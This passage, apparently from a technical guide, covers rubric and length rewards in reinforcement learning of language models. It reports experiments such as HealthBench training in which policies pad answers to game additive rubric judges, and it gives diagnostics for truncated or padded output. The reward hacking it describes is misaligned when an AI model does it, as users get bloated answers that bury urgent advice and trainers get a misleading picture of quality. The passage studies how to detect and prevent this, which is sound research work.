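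The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, with thinking switched off, on medical prompts with an additive rubric reward, then scored it on HealthBench in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on the criteria written for each prompt, the figure papers usually report. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of physician-written criteria not used in training. These check whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

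Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that prompt. One criterion is that a referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model, did the scoring. It agreed with physicians' labels almost as well as the average physician did (balanced F1 of 0.62 against 0.65), though it did worse on complex responses. When a judge from the same family as the training judge did the scoring, appropriateness fell by only 8.2 points, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

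### Shorter answers with the same fault

The researchers then changed the training one element at a time. The trained rows are averages over three seeds:

| Training reward | Characters per answer | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3,000 | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Additive rubric | 11,700 | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Additive, token limit halved | 6,800 | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Additive, criteria reweighted | 12,400 | 25.3 | 32.0 |
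| Same criteria, grouped | 10,400 | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 10,700 | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 9,800 | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Additive, plus an appropriateness criterion | 10,600 | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Protocol-level, plus an appropriateness criterion | 9,200 | 43.1 | 35.3 |
| Additive, KL penalty of 0.01 | 12,300 | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| Additive, KL penalty of 0.04 | 4,100 | 49.3 | 28.4 |
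| Protocol-level, KL penalty of 0.01 | 4,900 | 48.0 | 30.5 |

Halving the token limit from 8,192 to 4,096 made answers 42% shorter and barely changed appropriateness. This run probably tested the effect of a length penalty as well as a lower limit, because every run included a penalty like DAPO's that began 4,096 tokens before the limit and rose to 0.5 at the limit. With a limit of 4,096, the same settings would penalise length from the first token, by about 0.12 per 1,000 tokens. That would explain why answers shrank to roughly 1,700 tokens, far below the limit.

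However, the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the starting model's, so the experiment doesn't show what shortening them further would do. The additive run with the strongest KL penalty produced answers of 4,100 characters and scored 49.3, but the model had also learned little. The run that used one overall score is a clearer comparison. Its answers were 57% longer than the shortened ones, and it scored nearly ten points higher on appropriateness.

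Reweighting the criteria didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting items and duplicates no weight, and deducted points for needless tests. Each criterion was still scored separately, so the policy could still make up for a missed decision with easier items.

### Criteria that count only together

A *protocol-level rubric* changes how the points add up. Before training, a language model sorts the 20 to 30 criteria for a prompt into two to five dimensions that follow the stages of a clinical decision, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. It rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, which names something that makes the answer fail that dimension whatever else it contains. The reward is

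reward = (total weight of dimensions fully met) / (total weight of all dimensions)

A dimension's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights. Suppose a criterion carries a tenth of the total weight. In an additive rubric, meeting it always adds 0.1. If it belongs to a dimension of four equally weighted criteria, meeting it adds 0.4 when the other three are met and nothing otherwise. If each of the other three is independently met half the time, the expected gain is 0.4 × 0.5³, or 0.05. If each is met 90% of the time, the expected gain is 0.29. An isolated mention is therefore worth less than in an additive rubric, while the last missing criterion in a nearly complete dimension is worth more.

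Grouping the original criteria without rewording them produced most of the improvement, raising appropriateness to 34.9, compared with 36.8 for the full method. Scoring the whole checklist from 1 to 10 worked equally well, as did giving partial credit within each dimension. All-or-nothing grading therefore isn't essential, as long as no criterion earns points entirely on its own.

Merging everything into one pass-or-fail dimension also scored 36.9, but in about two thirds of the groups, all responses then received the same reward. In those groups, a length term alone would determine the ranking.

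In a further test, both policies wrote new answers under the same 2,048-token limit, and a judge compared them without seeing either rubric. Among pairs where the judge picked the same answer in both orders, the protocol-level policy won 83% in medicine and 79% in science. The limit prevented either policy from winning with very long answers, although lengths could still differ. The judge was also the model that had written the dimensions, but using dimensions written by another model changed appropriateness by less than two points.

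Grouping makes the judge's task harder because a protocol-level dimension is a compound criterion, meaning it requires several things. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which a training judge gave credit that the whole reference panel rejected. In 32.9% of them, the criterion was compound and the judge accepted an answer that missed one of its requirements.

Software could instead collect separate verdicts and check that all are positive, but then wrong rejections accumulate. If the judge recognises a met criterion 95% of the time and its errors are independent, an answer that meets all six criteria in a group passes only 74% of the time. Smaller groups and a stronger judge reduce both problems.

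### Where the result weakens

Regrouping the criteria was not enough in science. Additive training lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points, measured this time with four general criteria, including one on redundancy. Protocol-level rubrics recovered 7.5 points. Grouping the original criteria, using one overall score, and rewriting criteria individually each recovered at most 3.2 points.

The criteria may explain the difference, since many medical items require only a mention, whereas a science item might require a derivation. When the researchers added only the name of a checklist item, with no analysis, to 300 science answers, the additive reward stayed the same in 195. The policy had to add real content to score higher, and that content is less clearly padding. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's longer answers in 262 of 300 pairs, but GPT-5.6-luna, a second judge, preferred the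 starting model's answers in 90% of decided pairs.

Additive rubrics aren't always harmful. On ResearchQA, which rewards broad coverage of the scientific literature, the additive policy scored 62.9 and the protocol-level policy scored 61.1. On writing tasks, additive training raised appropriateness by 16 points.

Even in medicine, the protocol-level policy still scored well below the starting model on appropriateness and wrote more than three times as much. When judging without a rubric, GPT-5.6-luna chose the starting model over this policy in 80% of decided pairs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 33%.

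### Criteria that penalise errors

Before any training, the researchers also edited 300 of the starting model's medical answers to test how each reward changed. On a 100-point scale, recommending a needless high-risk test raised the additive reward by 0.3 and lowered the protocol-level reward by 5.8. Failure clauses can therefore reduce the reward for harmful additions. In training, removing most of these clauses lowered appropriateness by only 2.3 points, which could be due to chance because there were only three seeds.

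Under the stricter rule in *V-Rubrics*, a response loses both its answer reward and its rubric credit if the judge confirms a listed pitfall, so extra text can't offset the mistake. Avoiding a pitfall earns nothing, so an empty answer doesn't get the credit that some formulas would give it. But a good response loses both rewards if the judge wrongly confirms even one pitfall, so the rule best suits a few serious errors that are easy to recognise.

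Error criteria still need to be combined with positive criteria. When Weir and colleagues rewarded only the absence of listed mistakes, responses became so short that they had to add a minimum length. Error criteria also don't penalize padding that is accurate but off topic, because it contains no error.

### Criteria for relevance and conciseness

Penalizing that kind of padding requires a criterion about relevance or length. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested one that required the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Adding it raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with the additive rubric and from 36.8 to 43.1 with the protocol-level one, without lowering coverage. The criterion was heavily weighted, making up between a sixth and a third of the enlarged additive rubric.

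The gain is partly circular, because the new criterion describes almost the same thing the physicians' criteria measure. The training judge also applied the criterion poorly. The judge failed 54% of the starting model's answers, and when a stronger judge checked a sample of those failures, it found about half unwarranted. In practice, the criterion penalized extra detail much more reliably than it penalized losing the main advice. Adding rubric terms to the answers raised the failure rate from 54% to 82%, while deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57%.

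*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) condensed physicians' rubrics into 29 reusable criteria, and a language model selected the relevant ones for each prompt. One criterion is that the response should not be long, redundant or verbose. Another subtracts a point for unsafe, conflicting or potentially harmful advice. The reward had no length term, yet average answer length fell from 683 to 364 tokens. Reasoning length also fell, from 536 to 422 tokens, although the judge didn't read the reasoning.

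The conciseness criterion may explain little of the reduction in answer length. Training with the physicians' original rubrics shortened answers to 425 tokens, about four fifths of that reduction, even though HealthBench's rubrics mostly reward including things. Yang and colleagues didn't test either criterion separately. They also put the rubric in the training prompts, so the policy could follow it as an instruction.

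The tasks mattered too. In one task, the user asked the model to reformat a few facts about a child's ear infection as a clinical note. The original model added examination findings that nobody had reported, while the trained model used only the facts given. Extra text is often an error on tasks like this, so rubrics about accuracy also discourage length.

Yang and colleagues caution that a policy that gives short answers can still take shortcuts, such as using stock phrases, adding excessive disclaimers or concentrating on whatever the judge detects most easily. They recommend grading with independent human-written criteria and checking answers for repeated patterns.

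Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide related evidence from preference training. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, they derived five evaluation dimensions from 70 pairs of answers labeled with human preferences. One dimension favors concise wording without tangents. A judge used these dimensions to choose between pairs of answers, and the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on its choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from such pairs instead of from numerical rewards.

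| Training signal | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-guided judge | 54.2% | 57.0% | 42.8% | 42.2% |
| Skywork reward model | 55.1% | 50.3% | 44.8% | 41.5% |

Adjusting the scores for style raised the rubric-trained model's Arena-Hard win rate and lowered the Skywork-trained model's, which suggests that the rubric-trained model relied less on length and formatting. But Xie and colleagues took the Skywork results from another paper, and they didn't test the conciseness instruction on its own. Their judge also read all the dimensions before choosing an answer, so the benefit may come from judging the answer as a whole, as it did with the single overall score in medicine.

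### Rewriting a five-item rubric

Suppose a user writes: "I've been taking ibuprofen for my back, and today my stool is black. Is that normal?" Ibuprofen can cause bleeding in the stomach, and black stool can be a sign of it, so the user needs urgent care. An additive rubric for this question might contain:

| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1. Tells the user to get emergency care today | 5 |
| 2. Tells the user to stop taking ibuprofen | 3 |
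| 3. Explains that ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding | 3 |
| 4. Mentions stretches for back pain | 2 |
| 5. Mentions posture at work | 2 |

A short answer that covers the first three items scores 11/15, or 0.73. Adding an accurate paragraph on stretching and posture raises the score to 1.00. If the longer answer omits the advice to get emergency care, it scores 0.67, almost as much as the short answer.

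Grouping the existing items makes the reward for padding larger. If items 1 and 2 form one group and items 3 to 5 another, the short answer scores 8/15, or 0.53, and the irrelevant paragraph completes the second group and adds 0.47. The designer first has to remove items 4 and 5, ideally after a clinician confirms that the answer doesn't need them. The rewritten rubric has two dimensions:

1. **Urgent action, weight 8.** The answer tells the user to get emergency care today and to stop taking ibuprofen. It fails if it presents emergency care as optional or buries it under other advice.
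2. **Explanation, weight 3.** The answer explains that ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding and that black stool can be a sign of it.

An optional clause fails the second dimension if any paragraph doesn't help the user decide what to do about the black stool.

| Rubric | Short answer | Short answer plus paragraph | Paragraph but no emergency advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
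| Same items, grouped | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Rewritten | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Rewritten, with the relevance clause | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0 |

The third row meets the goal because the extra paragraph adds nothing to the score. The relevance clause also penalizes the paragraph, but it depends on a judgment that the training judge in the medical study often got wrong.

A length penalty would be a poor substitute for this rewrite. Suppose the paragraph has 150 tokens and the rubric has a weight of 0.5, as in the earlier examples. Under the additive rubric, the paragraph adds 0.133 to the reward, so the penalty kL/8000 would need a k of about 7 to cancel it. At that strength, 1,000 tokens of reasoning would lower the reward by 0.89, nearly as much as a correct answer adds. After the rewrite, the version without the paragraph gets a higher reward for any positive k.

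This arithmetic assumes that the judge applies the rubric as written. In the medical study, adding correct, relevant material that no criterion required still raised the additive reward by 22.7 points out of 100. In a comparison of 35 answers, similar additions raised the protocol-level reward by 48.8 points and the additive reward by 41.4. The padding test from the pilot run should also include accurate but irrelevant paragraphs. If they raise the average score by more than a plain paraphrase does, the rubric or the judge needs more work.

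### Change the rubric, add a length term, or do both

The rubric needs changing if irrelevant paragraphs raise the score, or if deleting the most important advice barely lowers it. In the medical study, that deletion lowered the score by only 0.9 points under the additive reward. A length term can't correct this, and it might train the policy to omit the advice to save tokens.

A length term is enough if the rubric passes both tests and the unwanted length is in the reasoning, which the judge doesn't read. It also suits answers that are correct and relevant but more detailed than users want. For these, the answer-length limits described earlier are easier to enforce than a judge's opinion of what counts as verbose.

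Many runs will probably need both a rubric rewrite and a length penalty, since even the policy trained with the protocol-level rubric wrote 9,800 characters. The KL results are a reason to rewrite the rubric first. A KL penalty can act as a length penalty, but with the additive rubric, one of strength 0.01 barely affected length or appropriateness. With the protocol-level rubric, the same penalty halved answer length and raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 48.0, while coverage stayed above the starting model's. The researchers didn't repeat this with an ordinary length penalty, but a rubric that rewards padding less should also need a weaker length penalty, so the designer should recalculate k after the rewrite.

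## Run the training and check for truncated or padded output

After choosing the rubric, the length term and its strength, the designer still has to decide when during training to apply the length term. A penalty can look harmless for the first few dozen steps and then ruin the policy, so this decision also depends on what the team measures as training runs.

### A penalty that worked for forty steps

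In *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, Dai, Liu and Si (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, which already reasons well, with Arora and Zanette's penalty at α = 0.2. They chose problems the model solved in two to six of eight attempts and sampled 16 responses to each. Responses got shorter as intended, but accuracy began to fall after about 40 steps.

Their remedy, GRPO-λ, applies the penalty to only part of each batch. The software ranks the groups by their share of correct responses, and only the top fifth get the length penalty. The rest get the ordinary reward of 1 or 0. With 128 prompts per batch, about 26 groups encourage brevity at each step. The table gives accuracy in per cent and average tokens, and the last column covers five tests, including the three shown:

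| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 95.4 / 2,370 | 93.4 / 5,577 | 74.1 / 15,326 | 81.9 |
| GRPO | 95.8 / 2,355 | 94.4 / 5,440 | 72.7 / 15,154 | 82.3 |
| GRPO with penalty, presumably before the collapse | 95.4 / 1,323 | 94.2 / 2,874 | 71.9 / 9,266 | 81.9 |
| GRPO with penalty, as many steps as GRPO-λ | 94.6 / 250 | 86.0 / 507 | 32.1 / 2,037 | 68.5 |
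| GRPO-λ | 95.5 / 1,114 | 96.0 / 2,990 | 74.4 / 8,714 | 83.4 |

After the collapse, the policy still solved 94.6% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, but its accuracy on AIME fell by more than half. A team that tested only on easy problems would have seen responses become almost 90% shorter while accuracy dropped by less than one point.

The abstract's 1.48% accuracy gain for GRPO-λ is relative to the earlier penalty run, but the 47.3% reduction in reasoning length is relative to the starting model. Compared with the penalty run, GRPO-λ shortened responses by only about 5%.

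Dai and colleagues explain the collapse by arguing that a policy should learn to be accurate before it learns to be brief. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may matter more, because it lets length determine the advantages in groups where every response is correct, and these groups become more common as the policy improves. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model without a length term and tracked the share of groups in which all eight responses earned the same reward. On prompts of mixed difficulty, that share rose from 26–29% in the first 25 steps to 61–70% in the last 25. Some of these groups were all wrong, but in the others a length penalty would have been the only training signal. GRPO-λ limits length pressure to a fifth of the batch, so length can't dominate the training signal this way.

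GRPO-λ compares groups only with each other, so on a batch of very hard problems it would still penalise length in the top fifth of groups, even if few of their responses were correct. Requiring, say, three quarters of a group's responses to be correct before penalising it would prevent that. Dai and colleagues also observed that accuracy became hard to maintain when they penalised too many groups, and that very easy training problems made length collapse quickly, but they give no figures for either. They show stable accuracy for 100 steps on one model, which doesn't rule out a later collapse.

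### A penalty that waits for accuracy

Length pressure does more damage when training starts from a base model that solves few problems. In *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization*, Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025) added Kimi k1.5's length reward from the first step. They tried weights from 0.01 to 1 on logic puzzles, and responses quickly became very short. This probably happened because, as described earlier, the policy learns to give short wrong answers when every response in a group is wrong. Kimi's developers had added the reward only after an initial stage without it, and the result supports their decision to wait.

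Yuan and colleagues changed the length reward in three ways:

1. It applies only to correct responses, and the shortest and longest correct responses set the scale.
2. Any correct response within 200 tokens of the shortest one gets the same bonus as the shortest. Groups whose lengths barely differ therefore get no length pressure.
3. The length reward is on only while the batch's accuracy is no more than a set margin, five percentage points in the logic runs, below the best batch accuracy so far.

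The later version, *Shorten After You're Right* (2026), calls this a lazy length penalty and describes it as starting only once accuracy is improving steadily. The 2025 formula is looser, because on the first step the best accuracy so far is that batch's own accuracy, so the condition holds however low it is. The rule therefore turns the penalty off when accuracy drops but doesn't delay its start. Early in training the penalty has little effect anyway, because few responses are correct.

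The best batch so far may also have had easier problems than usual. A moving average over 10 or 20 batches would make the brake less sensitive to chance differences between batches.

The comparison covers one logic setting and three published mathematics recipes. Each cell gives the final accuracy and the average response length at the last step:

| Length term | Logic puzzles | DeepScaleR | Open-Reasoner-Zero | SimpleRL-Reason |
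|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 / 2,632 | 47.2 / 3,072 | 43.0 / 840 | 42.2 / 791 |
| Kimi k1.5, from the first step | 9 / 33 | 0 / 9 | 0 / 8 | 0.1 / 9 |
| Arora and Zanette | 68 / 843 | 35.5 / 1,537 | 37.8 / 655 | 32.2 / 532 |
| ThinkPrune | 76 / 793 | 45.8 / 1,621 | 40.6 / 682 | 39.1 / 598 |
| Lazy penalty | 93 / 535 | 48.0 / 1,700 | 42.9 / 670 | 43.9 / 620 |

The lazy penalty kept or improved accuracy in three of the four settings and lowered it by 0.1 points in the other. The reduction in response length varied more than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports a 33% reduction for mathematics, averaged over the training steps, but that figure comes from DeepScaleR alone. The same calculation gives 12% for Open-Reasoner-Zero and 21% for SimpleRL-Reason.

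Arora and Zanette's penalty also exempts wrong responses, and it lowered accuracy without eliminating it. This is consistent with the exemption preventing the worst failure. Yuan and colleagues added the accuracy condition because the other two changes alone still gave unstable results in some of their training.

Delaying the length penalty probably wouldn't have helped Qwen3-8B in the experiment by Dai and colleagues, because the model was accurate from the first step. A penalty relative to the group average has no end point, since half of any group is always longer than the median. For a model that already reasons well, a target length such as LASER's addresses the problem more directly than a delay, because shortening a response below the target brings no extra reward.

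When the reward includes a rubric score, the brake should depend on correctness alone, because padding can keep the total reward rising while correctness falls. A brake tied to the total reward would not engage in that case.

### Tightening and loosening in cycles

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) describes a small model for voice assistants and game characters, trained from Google's Gemma 4 E4B by reinforcement learning alone. Both the reasoning and the answers grew considerably longer during training. For chat prompts, where a judge model supplies the reward, NVIDIA increased the group-relative length penalties on the reasoning and on the answer. For the other tasks, it turned off overlong filtering, so truncated responses counted as failures again.

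Those two changes controlled the length. NVIDIA then alternated between tighter and looser penalties, also switching the filtering on and off, and found that accuracy improved while verbosity stayed low. A plausible explanation is that the loose phases let the policy find longer solutions, which the tight phases then shorten. But NVIDIA doesn't report how long the phases lasted, how strong the penalties were or how a constant penalty would have done, so the method is worth testing but can't be copied directly.

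The finished model had a higher average score on 21 benchmarks than Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5-4B, and wrote fewer tokens than either. That result reflects the whole training, including its data. A team that tries cycles should compare checkpoints from the same point in the cycle, since length and accuracy may both vary within a cycle.

### All three rewards on one response

The runs by Dai and by Yuan had no rubric. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, mentioned earlier for its length curves, gives every response all three rewards. The policy, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, answers multiple-choice questions about sound, music and speech. Its reward is

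reward = 0.9 × correct + 0.1 × right format + 0.5 × rubric score + 0.15 × (1 − L/256)

where L is the number of reasoning tokens. The length term applies to correct and wrong responses alike.

The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the reasoning as well as the answer, and it rewrites the rubric during training. It first writes five criteria per question based on the recording. At each step, it compares the group's eight responses, proposes up to three new criteria, and checks every response against every criterion. The software drops any criterion on which all eight responses get the same verdict and keeps at most five of the rest, preferring those that split the group most evenly. The judge then sets new weights that add up to 1.

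Meeting a criterion with a fifth of the weight adds 0.1 to the reward, and every 100 tokens of reasoning subtract 0.059, so meeting that criterion offsets the penalty on about 170 tokens. In the notation of the earlier examples, k is about 4.7. This penalty is far stronger than the ones used there, but it suits reasoning of a few hundred tokens.

Dropping the unanimous criteria also keeps length from deciding the advantages alone, as long as at least one criterion remains to separate the responses. If none remains, every response gets a rubric score of 0.5, and length alone decides the advantages in a group of correct responses.

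Over 400 training steps, as noted earlier, responses shrank almost to nothing under the correctness and format rewards alone and kept growing when only the length penalty was missing. The researchers call this growth unbounded, but they cut responses off at 1,024 tokens. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Training | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 65.2 | 56.7 | 60.6 |
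| Correctness and format | 75.2 | 62.2 | 63.1 |
| The same, plus a fixed rubric | 76.2 | 63.6 | 65.4 |
| The same, plus an evolving rubric | 77.2 | 64.6 | 65.2 |
| Evolving rubric and length penalty | 78.0 | 65.8 | 65.9 |

The length penalty added between 0.6 and 1.2 points. MMAU and MMAR have 1,000 questions each, so a single score has a standard error of about 1.3 to 1.5 points, and gains this small could be chance. The results for other penalty weights also suggest this. Averaged over the three tests, accuracy was 69.0% without a penalty, 68.5% at a weight of 0.05, 69.8% at 0.10, 69.9% at 0.15 and 68.8% at 0.20. There is no obvious reason why a light penalty would lower accuracy, so the dip at 0.05 is probably noise. The researchers also chose the weights using the same tests they used for the final scores.

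The claim that the rubric and the penalty counteract each other's effect on length is better supported, since the length curves moved in opposite directions when one or both were missing. But the design omits two informative runs, one with correctness and a length penalty but no rubric, and one with a fixed rubric and a length penalty.

The run with almost no reasoning still scored ten points above the starting model on MMAU and less than three points below the full method. On AIME, however, the collapse in length cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy by more than half. A drop in length alone therefore can't show whether the policy has stopped reasoning too early.

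In the run without a penalty, a response that reaches 1,024 tokens without an answer loses its correctness and format rewards, so the run's lower scores could come from truncation, from padding that led the policy to wrong answers, or from both. The share of truncated responses would help separate these causes, but the study doesn't report it. The study also provides no evidence about padding in the answers themselves, because each answer is a single letter.

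Judge quality mattered more than the length penalty. When GPT-audio-1.5 replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro in both writing the rubric and judging with it, accuracy fell below that of training without a rubric.

### How a test limit distorts scores

A token limit during testing can change which of two models looks better. Chaudhry compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples responses from the model, keeps the correct ones and trains on those. Both methods trained Qwen3-4B-Base on counting problems with one integer answer. Any response that reached 4,352 tokens scored zero in both training and testing.

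That limit looked generous at the start. Chaudhry had set it at about 1.25 times the 99th percentile of the starting model's correct responses. But GRPO made responses longer, and a second test set used harder problems than those in training:

| Test set and limit | GRPO: accuracy (truncated) | Rejection sampling: accuracy (truncated) | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary problems, 4,352 tokens | 77.8% (7.6%) | 66.9% (3.1%) | 10.9 points |
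| Harder problems, 4,352 tokens | 31.5% (34.8%) | 28.5% (14.8%) | 3.0 points |
| Ordinary problems, 8,704 tokens | – | – | 15.0 points |
| Harder problems, 8,704 tokens | – | – | 11.5 points |

On the harder problems, the lead at the original limit was only about a quarter of the lead at twice that limit. Even the doubled limit cut off 11% to 31% of the GRPO policies' responses to these problems, depending on the training seed. Chaudhry decided on this second test after seeing the first results and treats it as exploratory.

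A team that can't repeat the test can at least calculate how far truncation might have moved the result. For models A and B,

smallest lead of A = accuracy of A − (accuracy of B + truncated share of B)

largest lead of A = (accuracy of A + truncated share of A) − accuracy of B

On the ordinary problems, GRPO leads by about 8 to 18 points, so it is ahead whether or not the truncated responses would have been correct. On the harder problems, the same formulas give a range from −12 to +38 points, so either model could be ahead. Scoring only the finished responses would not solve this, because the limit removes more of the hard problems from one model's results than from the other's.

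An output limit usually biases the comparison in favour of the length penalty. The penalised policy reaches the limit less often, so part of its higher accuracy may come only from finishing its answers. If the product will have the same limit, its users will benefit from that gain. Otherwise, the team should test both policies with a limit high enough for them to finish.

Long responses can also have causes that a length penalty shouldn't be used to fix. In an early version of the fine-tuning, Chaudhry left the end-of-response token out of the training, and the share of truncated validation responses rose to 36%. Small differences in accuracy between runs also call for caution, because running the same model on another machine changed its accuracy by up to 2.3 points on the ordinary problems and 5.0 on the harder ones.

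### What to log and how to read it

Every measurement below compares the policy with one trained the same way but without the length term. A few hundred fixed prompts are enough for routine checks. The team should sort them once into easy, medium and hard, by how often the starting policy solves them. If the team sorted them again at each checkpoint, easy problems that the policy no longer solved would move into the hard group, and the team would miss the drop in accuracy on easy problems.

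To count the tokens written after the first correct answer, the software finds the first place in the reasoning where the known answer appears as a conclusion and counts what follows. Suppose a length penalty cuts the reasoning from 3,000 tokens to 2,000, and the answer still first appears after 1,800. The policy has then mostly dropped repeated checking. Some checking catches errors, so the best count isn't zero. The measure doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, where the right letter can appear early by chance, and it should cover only problems solved both with and without the penalty.

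To compare answers at equal length, the team picks pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from each policy, that differ in length by no more than about 10%. A judge without the rubric sees each pair twice, once in each order, and chooses the better answer each time. If there are too few pairs, both policies can answer again with the same word count stated in the prompt. Matching lengths prevents a preference for brevity from deciding the result, as it could in the rubric-free grading described earlier.

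| What to log | Truncated reasoning | Padding | Real economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses truncated | High if the limit cuts them off, near zero if the policy has learned to stop early | May rise late in training, often with repetition | Low and steady |
| Length by correctness and difficulty | Falls on hard prompts along with accuracy | Grows on easy prompts or in wrong responses, with no gain in accuracy | Falls most on easy prompts, and accuracy on hard ones holds |
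| Reasoning and answer length | Reasoning falls, and working may move into the answer | Answer grows while correctness stays flat, or reasoning grows with no gain in either reward | Reasoning falls, and the answer stays about the same or loses only filler |
| Tokens after the first correct answer | Little change, but fewer responses reach the answer | High or growing | Fall, while the tokens before the answer change little |
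| Accuracy under a larger limit | Rises if the limit was the cause, otherwise stays low | Little change | Little change |
| Judge preference at equal length | May fall if the answers omit needed steps | No better than a tie, although the longer answers score higher on the rubric | A tie or better |

Falling accuracy on hard prompts is the main sign of truncated reasoning, and doubling the length limit shows which remedy to use. If accuracy recovers, the limit was cutting off sound reasoning. The team can then read a sample of the truncated responses to rule out loops and a missing stop token before raising the limit or filtering those responses out of training. If accuracy stays low, the policy has learned to stop early. The safest course is to return to the last checkpoint that still did well on hard prompts and continue with a weaker penalty, or with one that exempts prompts the policy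 rarely solves.

The remedy for padding depends on where the extra text is. If answers score higher on the rubric but do no better at equal length, the rubric or the judge needs to change, and answers that are still too long then need a length limit. If the reasoning grows after the first correct answer, a penalty on reasoning length is appropriate. If the growth is mostly in wrong responses, the loss formula is the likely cause.

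Truncated reasoning and padded answers can also occur together. When the length term counts the whole response and the rubric rewards a fuller answer, the policy may cut 500 tokens of reasoning and add 500 to the answer. Total length stays the same while both parts get worse, which is the main reason to log their lengths separately.

If accuracy on hard prompts holds, fewer tokens follow the first correct answer, and answers do at least as well at equal length, the penalty is removing waste. The team should then keep the penalty at its current strength, confirm the result with a second seed and continue the checks until training ends. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, the earlier penalty run would have passed a check on the averages, because it had cut responses by about 45% with no loss of average accuracy. But its AIME score was already about two points below the starting model's,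 which on 30 problems could have been noise or the first sign of the collapse.
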